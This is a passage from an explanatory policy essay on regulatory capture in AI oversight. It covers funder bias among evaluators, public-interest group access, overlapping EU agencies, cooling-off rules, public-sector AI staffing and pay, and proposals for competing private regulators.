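Companies can also use accusations of capture for their own ends. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate warnings about capture are sincere, and cite a 2021 study of how talk of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of taxis and similar services in Boston.

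### Can funders or shared beliefs capture evaluators?

Critics also accuse the people who evaluate AI of sharing an ideology or depending on the same funders. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and corporations dominate the AI safety agenda, and that this agenda has already influenced regulation in undesirable ways and can make harmful AI look respectable. Yew and Judge point to the AI Safety Fund, which funds independent research on evaluation partly with money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

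Other critics are more concerned about charities that worry about catastrophic risks. These charities' grants could encourage researchers to test for those risks and neglect others, such as discrimination or harm to workers. Wei and colleagues describe how companies can support academics who already agree with them, without having to change anyone's mind, and charities can do the same. Gardhouse and colleagues, who want better-resourced AI regulators, disclose support from two funders of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving.

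The main reply is that a charity has no product to sell, so it gains nothing from hiding a dangerous result. An evaluator funded by grants also has less to fear from an angry developer. This answers the worry about lenient testing well, unless the charity's donors own shares in a developer, but it doesn't answer the worry about which risks evaluators choose to study.

METR agreed that Anthropic's models had probably posed a low risk of catastrophe. This is some evidence against the charge of ideological bias, since an evaluator determined to find danger would have had little reason to agree. But it is only one case, and it can't show what METR might have found if it had studied other risks.

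Regulatory capture in the strict sense is influence by the regulated industry, so influence from charities doesn't count. But groups outside the industry can also shape regulation to serve their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, media companies, education and health care among those whose economic interests AI could threaten. A public body that sets the questions for evaluators should therefore hear from groups with different concerns, and the evaluators should not all have the same funders.

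### A seat and full access for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the law should let a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with a company, and take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator.

In the silence model, this gives the same evidence to someone the developer did not choose. The company might try to win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for its place. For AI, the group might need to examine confidential evidence under a duty of secrecy, which would limit what it could tell the public but not what it could tell a court or another regulator.

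The group might be too hostile and block sensible agreements. Competition for the seat offers some protection against this too, if whoever awards it values judgement as well as independence.

Academics and civil society groups can join the European standards committee, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that few do, often because they lack resources or don't know about it. An expert told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may come before a proposal exists, when the most powerful companies are already involved. Academics and civil society groups can therefore contribute much more if they are involved early, with money for staff and a legal right to see the evidence.

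### Overlapping agencies

Several regulators are harder for a company to influence than one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the EU's AI institutions as adequately resilient partly for this reason. They include the AI Office, the AI Board, a scientific panel, an advisory forum and at least 27 national authorities. But the paper also warns that some of the institutions with power to correct mistakes don't yet exist in most member states, and that the AI Act relies heavily on companies' assessments of their own systems.

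The number of agencies matters less than whether at least two of them can examine the same evidence. The EU mostly divides the work. National authorities generally oversee high-risk systems, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Under a 2026 amendment, the AI Office also takes over oversight of a system when its developer built the underlying model. This makes responsibility clearer but reduces the overlap. The scientific panel provides a more useful second check, because it can formally alert the AI Office to a risk.

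Overlap between agencies also has drawbacks. Companies may have to answer the same questions several times, and each agency may assume that another is dealing with a problem.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

Officials may be lenient towards a company that could later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. A cooling-off period weakens this incentive by making officials wait before they can take such a job.

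However, a long ban may discourage AI specialists from joining the government at all. A narrower rule could let former officials work in the industry but bar them from lobbying their old agency or working on cases they had handled. Somebody also has to enforce the rule, and one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI jobs to recognise a conflict of interest.

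Disclosure is easier to introduce but has a weak record. Most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence. One thought that publishing records of lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, and another had attended dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible. A third, however, thought American laws on lobbyists and foreign agents were effective because the government enforces them strictly.

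The published record of a regulator's meeting is useful mainly to a journalist, rival group or second agency that has the time to read it and the power to object.

### Expertise inside government

A regulator with its own experts is harder to mislead because it can check a company's claims. The EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread over six units with many other duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. METR had 30 staff for a much narrower range of work.

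Pay is one reason why recruitment is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical roles:

| Employer | Approximate salary range |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 |

No public body is likely to match the companies' pay, which at some of them exceeds $724,000 for certain roles. But the British institute shows that a government can pay considerably more than the EU does. Britain also gives its institute priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power to test advanced models. Higher pay would not fix all of the AI Office's staffing problems, since slow hiring procedures and pressure to balance nationalities have also left posts unfilled.

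Companies sometimes offer to supply the technical expertise that government lacks. Wei and colleagues report that the industry has funded technical staff in Congress. A former staffer they interviewed said that technical expertise made congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that rules become better informed or friendlier to the industry, and it is hard to tell which when the industry pays the staff.

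### Competing private regulators

Governments could also draw on private expertise. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that a government set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that did poor work. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from the industry it would cover.

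Private regulators could offer higher salaries than a public agency and change their methods more quickly. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that competition would also make them less likely to be captured, but its mathematical model doesn't include capture, so the model can't support that claim.

The model is more useful for deciding how to pay private regulators. If a regulator earns a reward only when it catches unsafe behaviour, companies can adjust their conduct to how closely it checks, which leaves the regulator little reason to develop better methods. *Both eyes open* recommends paying private regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government would need a way to discover what they had missed, such as repeating some of their tests.

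Competition can also encourage leniency when companies choose who checks them, as it did in vehicle testing and credit rating. The threat of losing their licence should discourage private regulators from being lenient, but it makes the licensing agency the obvious target for capture. The agency may also hesitate to withdraw a licence, because if one private regulator serves 60% of the market, doing so would leave most companies without approval until others could take over.

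If a public body assigned private regulators to companies, the regulators could compete for assignments on their record of finding faults. California's framework lets companies choose their own regulator.
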